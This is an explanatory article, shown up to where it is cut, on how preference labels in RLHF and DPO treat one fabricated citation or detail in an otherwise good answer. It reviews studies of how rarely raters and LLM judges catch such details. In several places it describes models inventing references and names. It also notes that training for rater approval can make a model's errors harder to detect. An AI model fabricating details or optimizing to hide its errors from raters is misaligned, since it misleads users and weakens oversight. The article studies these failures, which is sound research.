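# How whole-answer preference labels treat one fabricated detail inside an otherwise good answer

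## What a preference label records and what a fabricated detail is

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. After this pretraining, the model can continue a document but is not yet much use as an assistant, so developers then give it further training, called post-training. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, divides post-training as of 2026 into imitation of good example answers, training on preferences between answers, and training on tasks where a program can check the result.

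Preference training uses records of a person or program comparing two complete answers to a question and picking one. Each record contains the question, the two answers and the pick, but not which words decided it. Such a whole-answer preference label is clearly informative when one answer is better throughout. But models also fabricate details, such as a number, a name or a citation, and state them as fact in otherwise correct answers. It is much less clear whether a label on the whole answer is informative about those few words.

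### From two answers to a label

OpenAI set the pattern for preference labels with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. OpenAI split every ranking into pairs, so four ranked answers gave six labels and nine gave 36. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. When helpfulness to the user conflicted with other criteria, OpenAI prioritized helpfulness in the training labels, and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

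The contractors also filled in a form about the answers, with a yes-or-no item for "Hallucination", the field's usual word for made-up content. The form didn't record where in an answer the made-up content appeared. OpenAI used only the comparisons to turn labels into scores.

Other projects also discard information at this point. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook, that raters often use a graded scale, for instance eight steps from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, which developers then reduce to a binary signal. The chapter also notes that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown. This matters for false details because both answers in a pair may be wrong, and the label looks the same when they are.

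Human raters still provide some preference labels. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid workers. In several published recipes, though, a language model compares the answers. A simple version, in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) on a family of Japanese models, is to sample four answers from the model, have a second model score each one, and pair the highest-scored answer with the lowest-scored.

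*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the preference data for the open model Olmo 3, which included 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model and another 125,000 labeled only by which model wrote each answer. In the second set, the answer from a large model (Qwen3-32B) was always labeled preferred over the answer from a much smaller model in the same family (Qwen3-0.6B), even if the large model had invented a citation.

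### From labels to a trained model

Developers who use reinforcement learning first turn the labels into a reward model. This is a second language model, fitted with an output layer that gives any answer a single score. The usual link between scores and labels is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

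Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.8, the gap is 0.4. σ(0.4) is about 0.60, so the model predicts that a rater will pick A about 60% of the time. As Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling*, the prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores would not change it.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. The loss for each label is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). In the example, the loss is 0.51 if the label favors A and 0.91 if it favors B, and a label that contradicts the current scores changes them more. Over many comparisons, these changes balance out. If raters pick A in 60 comparisons out of 100, A's score settles at ln(60/40), or about 0.41, above B's.

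In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved the general version. If giving each answer a single score can reproduce the rates at which answers beat one another, training on this loss recovers those rates, given enough data and a flexible enough model. If no such scores exist, training finds the nearest approximation. In both cases it fits what the raters picked, so an answer's truth affects the result only as far as it influenced their picks.

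Next comes the policy, meaning the language model that the developers actually want to improve. It writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the policy near its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it learned from. In symbols, the policy maximizes the average of

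r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward r is one number for the whole of y.

The reward model turns out to be dispensable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution to the penalized problem above. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales by a factor that depends only on the prompt. Turn this around and the score of an answer equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term for the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so that term cancels, and what remains can go straight into the loss:

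−log σ( β log[π(winner)/π_ref(winner)] − β log[π(loser)/π_ref(loser)] )

If β = 0.1 and training makes the policy 55 times as likely as the starting model to write A, while leaving the probability of B unchanged, the implicit score gap is 0.4, which again gives a 60% preference for A. LLM-jp-4 and Olmo 3 were both trained with this method, DPO for short, on the pairs described above. DPO needs no separate reward model or sampling loop, but it still takes a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one.

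### What counts as a fabricated detail

A fabricated detail is a specific number, name, date, quotation or citation that the model invented and stated as fact. The first insulin treatment is a useful subject for examples because the facts are settled. On 11 January 1922, doctors in Toronto injected Leonard Thompson, a 14-year-old with diabetes, with a pancreatic extract that Frederick Banting and Charles Best had developed. The extract was too impure to do much good. James Collip purified it, and a second course, starting on 23 January, worked.

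An answer about Thompson's insulin treatment can go wrong in ways that involve no fabrication. It might describe insulin from cattle and pigs as the standard treatment, which was right in 1975 but is now outdated. It might omit the failed first injection, which makes the story too tidy but adds no false sentence. It might give the correct years for the treatment and for Thompson's death, 1935, and then conclude that he lived another twenty-three years, a reasoning error that any reader can catch by subtraction. Or it might place the whole episode in Paris in 1905. A rater who knows anything about the subject will reject that answer because the whole account is wrong, so a label on the whole answer works well in this case.

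An invented citation doesn't affect the rest of the answer, and nothing in the answer contradicts it. To expose it, someone has to search for the cited paper and fail to find it.

The definition is hard to apply because "invented" describes where a detail came from, and an outsider has only the text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) explains that measuring honesty would require comparing a model's output with its "belief", which the researchers had no way to infer, so they measured whether statements were true instead. Anyone who counts fabricated details from the text alone makes the same substitution, and so counts some honest mistakes as inventions.

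### How common the small error is

The best measurement of how small these errors are comes from *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a training method that penalizes only the false words. In its pilot study, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote eight responses to each question in FinLLM-Eval, a set of financial questions that a model must answer from supplied documents. False tokens (words or pieces of words) made up 2.77% of a response on average, with a median of 1.87%, but 94.7% of the groups of eight contained at least one response with a false detail.

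In this count, a claim is "false" if the supplied documents contradict it or fail to support it, so a true fact from elsewhere would count as false, as would an arithmetic error. The automatic evaluator also raises false alarms. When human annotators checked it on 90 samples, 81.3% of its hallucination verdicts held up. The exact figures are therefore approximate, but only a much worse evaluator would overturn the broad pattern, which is that errors make up a very small part of a response but occur in many responses.

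The errors also cluster. Groups in which at least five of the eight responses had a false detail accounted for 76.6% of all the hallucinations. Two responses drawn at random from a group with exactly five bad ones will both contain a false detail about 36% of the time, which leaves the rater no clean answer to reward.

Qwen3-8B is a weak model by the standards of 2026. Before any special training, 34.6% of its responses on this benchmark were free of false claims, compared with 96.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 under the same protocol. Strong models rarely make this mistake when given the documents, but the benchmark does not test how often they make it from memory. Small local errors also occur outside finance. *Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same observation about models that describe images, where an object that isn't there often takes up a small part of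 an otherwise faithful description.

### One answer and three rivals

Suppose a user asks how the first insulin treatment came about, and the model writes answer A. The answer is 300 tokens long and accurate except for its only reference, "Nobody, Imaginary Medicine Journal 1922". Neither the author nor the journal exists. The wording is deliberately absurd so that no reader mistakes it for a real source, but a model would write a reference that looks ordinary, and the example assumes that it looks ordinary to the rater. The reference takes up 8 tokens, or 2.7% of the answer, which is close to the average in the financial pilot.

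| Answer | Account of the treatment | Reference | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | full, accurate | invented | 300 tokens |
| B | same as A | none | 292 tokens |
| C | same as A | real | about 300 tokens |
| D | shorter, accurate | none | about 150 tokens |

The real reference in C is the report that Banting, Best and three colleagues published in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* in March 1922.

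A loses to B, C or D when raters prefer it in fewer than half of the comparisons with that answer, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the share into a difference in score. If raters pick A over B 40% of the time, the invented reference lowers A's score by 0.41 points relative to B's. If they pick A 10% of the time, it lowers the score by 2.2 points. If they pick A 60% of the time, the reference raises A's score by 0.41 points, so the labels reward the model for making it up.

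Comparing A with B sets an invented reference against no reference. C looks as well sourced as A until somebody looks up the two papers. The comparison with D is the hard one because even a careful rater might choose A's fuller account and ignore its bad citation. Length by itself also tends to help an answer. In the unfiltered preference data for *Olmo 3* (2025), the chosen answer was the longer one in a significant portion of pairs.

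The three results may also be inconsistent with one another. A rater might overlook the invented reference when comparing A with B, yet check it when comparing A with C, because two answers that cite different papers for the same event invite a search. Suppose raters pick A over B 60% of the time, C over B 60% of the time, and C over A 90% of the time. No set of single scores can reproduce these rates, because the first two imply that A and C are equally good. Pukdee and colleagues analyze this case, in which training can only find the closest fit. With equal numbers of each comparison, the fitted scores predict that C beats A 76% of the time and that A beats B only 46% of the time. Although raters preferred the answer with the invented reference to the one with no reference, the reward model would score it slightly lower, only because of the pairs that contained C. Without those pairs, the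 model would score it higher.

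## Whether raters notice an invented detail

A rater can mark answer A down for its invented reference only after noticing that the reference is invented. The detection rate is the share of false details that a rater or judge notices. The ideal experiment would plant one false reference in a long, good answer, show it alongside a clean answer to people doing ordinary paid rating work, and count how many objected. The closest published studies used crowdworkers, contractors, medical experts and peer reviewers doing other tasks. In the studies that allow a detection rate to be calculated, it ranges from about one error in eight to about four in five, depending heavily on the kind of error and whether the evidence was at hand.

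### Reading without looking anything up

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, recruited 419 people in the United States in January 2024 through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. They took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each: a true one, one with a subtle fabrication and one with a gross fabrication. In one example, the true answer gave a color as white, the subtle version changed it to a "pale violet hue", and the gross version made it neon green and added a secret kept by the world's space agencies.

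Each participant saw 18 answers one at a time, six of each kind. They could like, dislike or share each answer, and then rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. Ratings of 4 or 5 counted as correct for true answers, and ratings of 1 or 2 counted as correct for fabricated ones.

| Answer | Mean accuracy rating | Correct judgments | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.99 | 72.28% | 71.1% | 10.4% |
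| Subtle fabrication | 3.21 | 28.56% | 52.1% | 27.8% |
| Gross fabrication | 2.43 | 52.94% | 34.2% | 47.9% |

Participants did worse than chance on the subtle fabrications. Random ratings would be right 40% of the time, because two of the five ratings count as correct. Participants' average rating was 3.21, slightly on the accurate side of "unsure".

Dislikes are this experiment's closest equivalent to a training label, since ChatGPT collects feedback through similar buttons. People disliked 27.8% of the subtly false answers and 10.4% of the true ones, so the fabrication accounts for only about 17 percentage points. They still liked more than half of the subtly false answers.

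For about half of the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information. These participants detected 31.76% of subtle fabrications and 57.39% of gross ones, compared with 25.28% and 48.39% for those who saw no warning. The warning did not make people doubt the true answers. So some participants could have caught the error but weren't looking for it. Even with the warning, though, participants missed more than two-thirds of the subtle fabrications.

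These raters were untrained, rated single answers in about 43 seconds each, and weren't asked to look anything up. Paid raters might do better because they have instructions and practice, and some of them search. But the false color was the whole point of its answer, and a reader is more likely to question that than an invented reference at the end of a 300-token answer.

### Paid raters

People with better qualifications and far more time also miss many errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes a test at OpenAI of contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written, then had contractors review such code and describe what was wrong with it. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took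 a median of about 50 minutes per item. They still caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT did when prompted to review the code, and fewer than CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to criticize answers.

The researchers read the human reviews to find out why. The main reason was that contractors made fewer comments than the models, followed by missing knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and then the difficulty of the bugs themselves. Contractors who planted bugs were told to test them on a model and check that it missed each one at least one time in three. The planted bugs were more severe than those raters had reported in ordinary work. They were also harder to catch, as expected, because the ordinary bugs were ones that someone had already caught.

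The catch rates for code probably don't transfer to prose. A reviewer can run a program and watch it fail, whereas an invented reference leaves the rest of the answer intact. But a subtle bug may take long reasoning to find, while one search can expose an invented journal if the rater thinks to do it. The reasons reviewers miss bugs should transfer better, since a rater of prose can also stop too early or not know the subject.

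McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT over a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked "flawless". Most of this data was not about code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and a rater who sees a critique may also accept a problem that isn't there. Still, the 6% suggests that a second unaided rater would not have recovered many of the errors.

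The most direct evidence on prose comes from *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), in which 20 annotators checked 541 chatbot answers to medical questions, first as a whole and then section by section. The annotators were medical experts, students training for medical professions and AI researchers. GPT-5 then checked the same sections for errors. Where the annotators disagreed with one another or with GPT-5, general practitioners and a separate group of fact-checkers adjudicated.

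An individual annotator caught about 20% of the confirmed errors. By the general practitioners' rulings, AI researchers caught 37%, students 22% and medical experts 12%. When annotators flagged a section, they were right 75% to 87% of the time, so their main failing was missing errors. Not all the missed errors were trivial. Before seeing anyone's comments, the general practitioners judged that 35% of the disputed sections contained an error that would hinder the patient.

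The instructions account for some of the misses. Verifying references was not part of the annotators' task, although they could mark a reference they already knew to be wrong. They would therefore not have been expected to check the reference in answer A. The referees did count bad references as errors, and comments about citations came up in about a fifth of the sections where they confirmed an error. The referees also saw the earlier comments before giving a final verdict, which may have persuaded some of them that there was an error when there was none. Both effects make the annotators look worse at finding errors than they were.

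Cecil and Freedman repeated the exercise on MedExpert, a collection of chatbot answers that experts had already checked. In 65 sections GPT-5 reported an error where the original experts had marked none, and the referees agreed with GPT-5 on 78% of them, though some of these errors were of kinds MedExpert wasn't designed to record. Based on these results and those of Nahar and colleagues, it seems a fair guess that raters notice 20% to 30% of subtle errors when nobody tells them to look. The rate could easily be lower for an invented reference that looks ordinary.

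### People and models with a search engine

Searching helps raters notice invented details, but it takes time. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked 475 people from Prolific to research whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were accurate. They rated about 25 sentences an hour and matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of several people raised this to 80.6%. An AI fact-checker that could use a search engine reached 87.7%.

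These figures cover true and false sentences together, so they don't show how often raters caught the false ones. If most of the sentences were true, a rater could score well and still miss many of the false ones.

In a later round, people from the same pool reached 82.7% without help. By then they had more practice, but they also took more time. Across that round's four experiments, some of which included AI assistance, people completed 13 ratings an hour, about half the earlier pace. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from practice and how much from the extra time.

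The raters in this experiment also knew which sentence to check, unlike a rater who compares two whole answers. If each answer had a dozen sentences, checking both at 2.4 minutes per sentence would take about an hour. None of these studies measured how long commercial raters get for an ordinary comparison, but an hour seems unlikely.

The human majority was more accurate than the AI fact-checker on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident (71.3% against 60.5%). Using people's verdicts for these sentences and the model's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, or 91.3% when people could see the evidence the model had found. Showing them the model's reasoning and verdict as well was a mistake, because they then repeated its errors.

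GPT-5 also did much better than individual people in Cecil and Freedman's experiment, finding 71% to 80% of the confirmed errors, depending on which referees judged them. These figures overstate its performance because its own reports helped determine which sections the referees examined. In new runs that weren't used to choose the sections, GPT-5 and a Gemini model found between 59% and 74%, roughly three times the human rate. People and models can also miss the same errors. In 35 sections that should have contained a planted error, neither the annotators nor GPT-5 reported one.

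An LLM judge that produces preference labels may not do as well as GPT-5 did for Cecil and Freedman, who prompted it to look for factual problems one section at a time, with particular attention to names and numbers. A judge picking the better of two complete answers has a broader task and may not look for such errors at all.

### Experts and invented references

Doctoral-level specialists do not reliably catch planted errors in their own fields. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), AI systems wrote long research reports on questions that specialists had proposed in areas where they had published. The specialists then checked claims from the reports. A quarter of these claims were hidden tests with known answers, and most of the tests were sentences from the reports that the researchers had made false, for example by inserting an invented reference or reversing cause and effect.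 The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

The specialists labeled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. About four out of five of these claims were false, so they must have gotten between 51% and 76% of the false ones right, depending on how they did on the true ones. This is well above the rate for Cecil and Freedman's annotators, but the specialists had good reason to suspect every sentence.

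Expert reviewers of scientific papers also let through the kind of error found in answer A. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology, including their workshops. They found 295 papers that cited at least one work that does not exist, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) uses a scan by GPTZero, an AI-detection company, of 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The company found 100 invented references in 53 papers. Three to five expert reviewers had read each of those 53 papers.

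These counts don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many invented references the reviewers caught, in these papers or in ones they rejected. Authors can also change a reference list after review, so the reviewers may never have seen some of the false entries. A reviewer's main job is to judge the research. The median paper in Sakai and colleagues' sample had 39 references, and few reviewers are likely to look up all of them. Reviewers resemble raters in this respect, because both have to judge a whole text.

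Some of the errors could be noticed without expertise. A paper published in 2025 cited a preprint as "Anticipated for NeurIPS 2024", which anyone reading the reference list could have questioned because that conference had already taken place.

### Which details escape

Plausible details are the easiest to miss. The clearest evidence is the gap between subtle and gross fabrications in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, but real cases can be much more convincing than a violet hue. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, identified 30 invented references in 14 papers. One had a real title and the correct venue, but all of the authors were wrong. The names belonged to prominent researchers in the field, so they would have reassured a reader who knew it.

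Readers also use the quality of a text as a clue to whether it contains errors. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. Among those who had come across hallucinations, 58% said they recognized them mainly by poor content quality. The survey relies on users' memories and leaves out every hallucination they failed to notice. But if most people do rely on this clue, it won't help them when the rest of the answer is good. Confident wording also makes errors harder to notice, and training a model to win raters' approval can make its errors harder for them to spot.

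Some details take much longer to check than others. A date may take seconds to look up, while Huang and colleagues note that a single claim in a research report can take hours. The invented reference in answer A is relatively quick to check. A reference to a real paper that does not support the claim would take longer, because the rater would have to find the paper and read it.

Raters can rely on their own knowledge instead of searching, but only within a narrow area. Sakai and colleagues think that only people whose expertise closely matches the cited work are currently likely to notice an invented reference. A historian of medicine might know the journals of 1922 well enough to doubt the one in answer A, but few raters have that background.

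Finally, readers may miss an error because there is so much else to read. About two-thirds of the papers that Sakai and colleagues identified had only one or two suspicious references, usually in a long list of sound ones. Most of the longer medical answers that Cecil and Freedman's annotators gave the highest possible overall score had at least one section with an error. But even when an answer had only one or two sections and all of them contained errors, the most common overall score was still fully accurate. Neither study varied the length of a text while keeping the error the same, so the effect of length remains uncertain.

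### Failing to check and being unable to

Some raters miss an error because they do not check the claim, and others because they could not tell whether it was true even if they checked. The label looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Instructions, warnings and time can get raters to check, but a rater who cannot judge a claim needs evidence or has to pass the claim to someone else.

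Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, came closest to separating the two, because they put the evidence on the screen. They showed tables from company reports to 2,784 crowdworkers. Each table came with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI's reading of the table, and workers had to decide whether the figure was right. They caught 82% of the errors when the figure had a wrong digit, about 77% when it came from the wrong place in the table, and 31% when they had to apply the accounting rules printed on the screen to see the error. The study used only ten tables, so each rate is based on very few.

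Anyone who compared the two numbers could have seen a wrong digit, so the 18% of digit errors that workers missed were failures to check. The low rate for the accounting rules looks more like inability. Workers spent about 55 seconds on a screen whether they got it right or wrong, and offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no difference. The £0.75 bonus was small, but the researchers think many workers were already doing their best.

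Extra effort discouraged people from reporting errors. Workers rejected fewer figures in a version of the task where they also had to enter the correct figure for each one they rejected. People with a favorable view of AI also let more errors through than skeptics did.

Annotators can miss errors even when they have the source. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a review of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labeled as factually consistent. The researchers checked possible errors suggested by a language model and found errors in 128 of the summaries (26%).

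The medical experts in Cecil and Freedman's experiment caught the fewest errors, which may also be largely because they did not check the answers. Students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the medical experts could rely on what they already knew. The comparison is rough because the groups did not see the same set of answers.

The specialists in the experiment by Huang and colleagues seem to have struggled mainly with finding the evidence. In later rounds, an AI system that disagreed with a specialist's label had to submit its evidence, and the specialist decided whether to change the label. After four rounds with increasingly capable systems, accuracy on the hidden claims had risen from 60.8% to 90.9%. Some of this may have come from seeing the claims again or from deferring to the AI, but the specialists could correct most of their errors once somebody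 showed them where to look.

That kind of help depends on the AI system finding the error first. In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, without letting them run the code. The contractors' accuracy fell as the problems got harder. Critiques from a language model made no significant difference, because the model could not find the bugs either.

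## How much a false detail counts when two answers are compared

A rater who notices an invented detail may still prefer the answer that contains it, because that answer may be fuller or clearer than its rival and the rater can give only one verdict on the pair. The effect on the labels therefore depends on how much a false detail counts as well as on how often raters notice it. Experiments that compare a correct answer with a flawed one measure the combined effect, and they suggest that one small error makes raters only slightly less likely to prefer an answer.

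### One minor error in 100 words

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, compared answers to 40 questions that need no special expertise, such as how best to deal with stress. GPT-4 wrote twelve answers to each question, six of about 100 words and six of about 50. Each set of six had a correct answer, one with a single minor factual error, one with about three minor errors, one with about three major errors, and two that had the facts right but made the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. The researchers read every answer and edited those that didn't follow the instructions given to GPT-4.

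The minor errors were mostly fabricated names and numbers. One answer about stress recommended meditation guided by "a professional like John Zen". The major errors were bad facts or bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day.

Wu and Aji paired each type of answer with every other type on every question, once in each order, which made 5,280 comparisons (66 pairs of types × 40 questions × 2 orders). They hired 377 crowd workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who judged about 14 pairs each and had to wait 20 seconds before they could choose the better answer or declare a tie. Twenty experts judged a sample of 200 comparisons, spending about two minutes on each. They were experts in English rather than in the subjects of the questions, and all had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early model from Anthropic,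 served as LLM judges.

Wu and Aji reported the results as Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. All types start at 1000 points, and a type takes points from the types it beats. The gap between two ratings implies how often the higher-rated type wins:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The crowd workers' verdicts gave the correct 100-word answer 1091 points and the answer with one minor error 1074. The gap is 17 points, 10^(−17/400) is about 0.907, and 1/1.907 is 52.4%. This is the Bradley-Terry formula in a different unit. A gap of 400 Elo points equals a gap of ln(10), or 2.30, between Bradley-Terry scores, so 17 points amount to about 0.10. The same calculation gives the rate at which the correct 100-word answer beats each of these rivals:

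| Rival | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52.4% | 53.6% | 59.5% | 57.8% |
| About three minor errors | 58.4% | 68.9% | 83.0% | 68.9% |
| About three major errors | 59.4% | 82.6% | 97.3% | 87.7% |
| Correct facts, spelling mistakes | 57.1% | 53.4% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| Correct, but half the length | 66.7% | 68.3% | 90.2% | 82.4% |

These rates are calculated from the ratings, not counted directly from votes. A tie counts as half a win. If 30% of the crowd workers' verdicts were ties, for example, a rate of 52.4% would mean the correct answer won 37.4% of the comparisons and lost 32.6%.

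Human raters preferred a correct answer to one with a single minor error only slightly more than half the time. LLM judges penalized the error more, but by their ratings the flawed answer would still win about two comparisons in five. Experts and LLM judges penalized answers with several errors much more heavily, while crowd workers penalized them barely more. Crowd workers rated a correct answer cut to half its length below a full-length answer with three major errors.

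The crowd workers' gap for one minor error is small enough to be chance. Each type appeared in 880 of their comparisons, and two equally good types could easily finish 17 points apart. By a rough calculation, though, a true rate above 60% is very unlikely. The experts' 53.6% is much weaker evidence. In a sample of 200, the correct answer and the answer with one minor error would have been compared directly only about three times, so the figure depends almost entirely on how each compared with other types.

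Raters would probably penalize the error more if the two answers were otherwise identical. GPT-4 wrote each answer separately, so the answers in a pair also differed in wording and content, which could decide the verdict. Crowd workers and experts agreed with each other barely more than by chance (a kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests that many verdicts were careless or a matter of taste. But real training pairs usually consist of separately written answers too, and raters' tastes also affect those labels.

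### A longer answer with an error against a shorter one without

Wu and Aji's ratings also cover a pair like answers A and D in the insulin example: a 100-word answer with one minor error and a 50-word answer with none. The ratings imply that the longer, flawed answer would win 64.5% of the time when crowd workers judge, 65.1% with experts, 77.3% with Claude-1 and 86.3% with GPT-4.

Preferring the longer answer can be reasonable, since it usually contains more true information and a reader might accept one wrong number in exchange. The LLM judges' prompt also listed level of detail as a factor to consider. But some of GPT-4's verdicts are hard to defend on these grounds. It rated the 100-word answer with three minor errors above the short correct one. Its written explanations show that it also sometimes preferred a long answer with several major errors even after noticing them, so better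 detection would not have changed those labels.

### Asking about accuracy separately

Wu and Aji also asked crowd workers, experts and GPT-4 to judge each pair separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language. If raters notice an error but let other qualities outweigh it, the error should affect their accuracy verdict. Asking about accuracy separately should make little difference when they miss the error altogether.

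| Judge | Gap in overall verdicts | Gap in accuracy verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 17 points (52.4%) | 30 points (54.3%) |
| Experts | 25 points (53.6%) | 90 points (62.7%) |
| GPT-4 | 67 points (59.5%) | 80 points (61.3%) |

Among the experts, the gap between the correct 100-word answer and the one with a single minor error more than tripled. This suggests that they had noticed errors that their overall choices did not reflect, although the small expert sample makes the size of the increase uncertain. The crowd workers still saw the two answers as nearly equal in accuracy, so most of them had probably missed the error.

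Length influenced even the accuracy verdicts. Crowd workers and experts rated the 100-word answer with an error as more accurate than the 50-word answer without one, with implied win rates of 59.0% and 57.1% respectively. GPT-4 rated the error-free answer as more accurate, but only when separate prompts asked for each of its three verdicts. When a single prompt asked for all three, it also rated the longer, flawed answer as more accurate, with an implied win rate of 60.6%. Developers may therefore learn less from an accuracy question added to an existing form than from one asked alone.

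GPT-4 also rated the answer with the error 81 points lower for language, although an invented name does not make a sentence less grammatical. Either the error itself lowered the language rating, or the flawed answers were a little worse written. If they were worse written, some of the accuracy gap may not be due to the error either.

### What an overall rating responds to

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how heavily raters penalize factual errors compared with other faults. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest taken from the original datasets. One group of Prolific workers marked which of ten faults each text had, including factual errors, repetition, irrelevant content and refusing a reasonable request. A different group rated the overall quality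 of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important.

The researchers then fitted a regression to predict the overall rating from the faults:

predicted rating = b − w₁f₁ − w₂f₂ − … − w₁₀f₁₀

Here b is the rating of a text with no faults, each f records whether a fault is present, and each w is the number of points that fault takes off. The model is a Lasso regression, which sets a weight to zero unless the fault improves the prediction enough. Six of the ten faults kept a nonzero weight. Refusal had the largest by a wide margin, while factual errors and misrepresenting the user's request had much smaller ones.

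Raters therefore penalized an answer that declined the task more than an answer that was wrong. Refusing a whole request is different from leaving out one reference, so the result doesn't show that they would penalize answer B. It suggests that raters may prefer a confident, made-up answer to "I don't know" when a model cannot answer a question at all.

Raters may penalize errors they know about more than the small weight suggests. Workers agreed less on which texts contained factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on which were refusals (0.94), and unreliable marks shrink a regression weight. If many texts marked as correct actually contain errors, the difference in average rating between the "correct" and "incorrect" texts will understate the true penalty.

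Hosking and colleagues' next experiment showed that workers did miss many errors. The researchers told models to answer in a particular style, collected workers' marks on 1,500 answers, and checked 300 of those answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Style the model was told to use | Marked by workers | Marked by the researchers |
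|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Among answers written with no instruction about style, the researchers found errors in nearly five times as many as the workers did. The ratio was eleven to one for authoritative answers and less than two to one for cautious answers. The workers' instructions asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers' percentages are rough, since they come from about 60 answers per style, but the difference between the styles is large. Raters are likely to encounter fabricated details in confident text, where they miss the most errors.

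More assertive answers also got higher overall quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68), though it is unclear whether raters like confidence or whether good answers sound more confident. Cautious answers got the worst ratings, but the instruction to be cautious also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, which probably explains some of the drop.

An answer's general quality can affect how raters judge its facts. As an attention check, the researchers included some texts that a model had written for a different prompt. These should have been no less factual than the others, but raters marked them as factually wrong more often, apparently because they were bad answers. If the reverse also happens, raters would be less likely to mark an error in a good answer, but the experiment did not test this.

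The workers who looked for faults also gave overall ratings, which tracked the faults more closely than ratings from the group that judged only quality. Looking for errors first seems to make raters give errors more weight in the same 1-to-5 score.

### Experts who had already marked the errors

If noticing errors were the main difficulty, people who had just highlighted every error in two answers should choose well between them. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) had people do this for the HaluQuestQA dataset, described in *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*. The dataset has 698 questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, each with its most popular human answer and a GPT-4 answer of similar length. People with degrees in the relevant field, from physics to law, highlighted factual errors, irrelevant passages, missing information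 and unhelpful references or examples. They then weighed the good and bad points and chose the better answer, taking 15 to 20 minutes per question.

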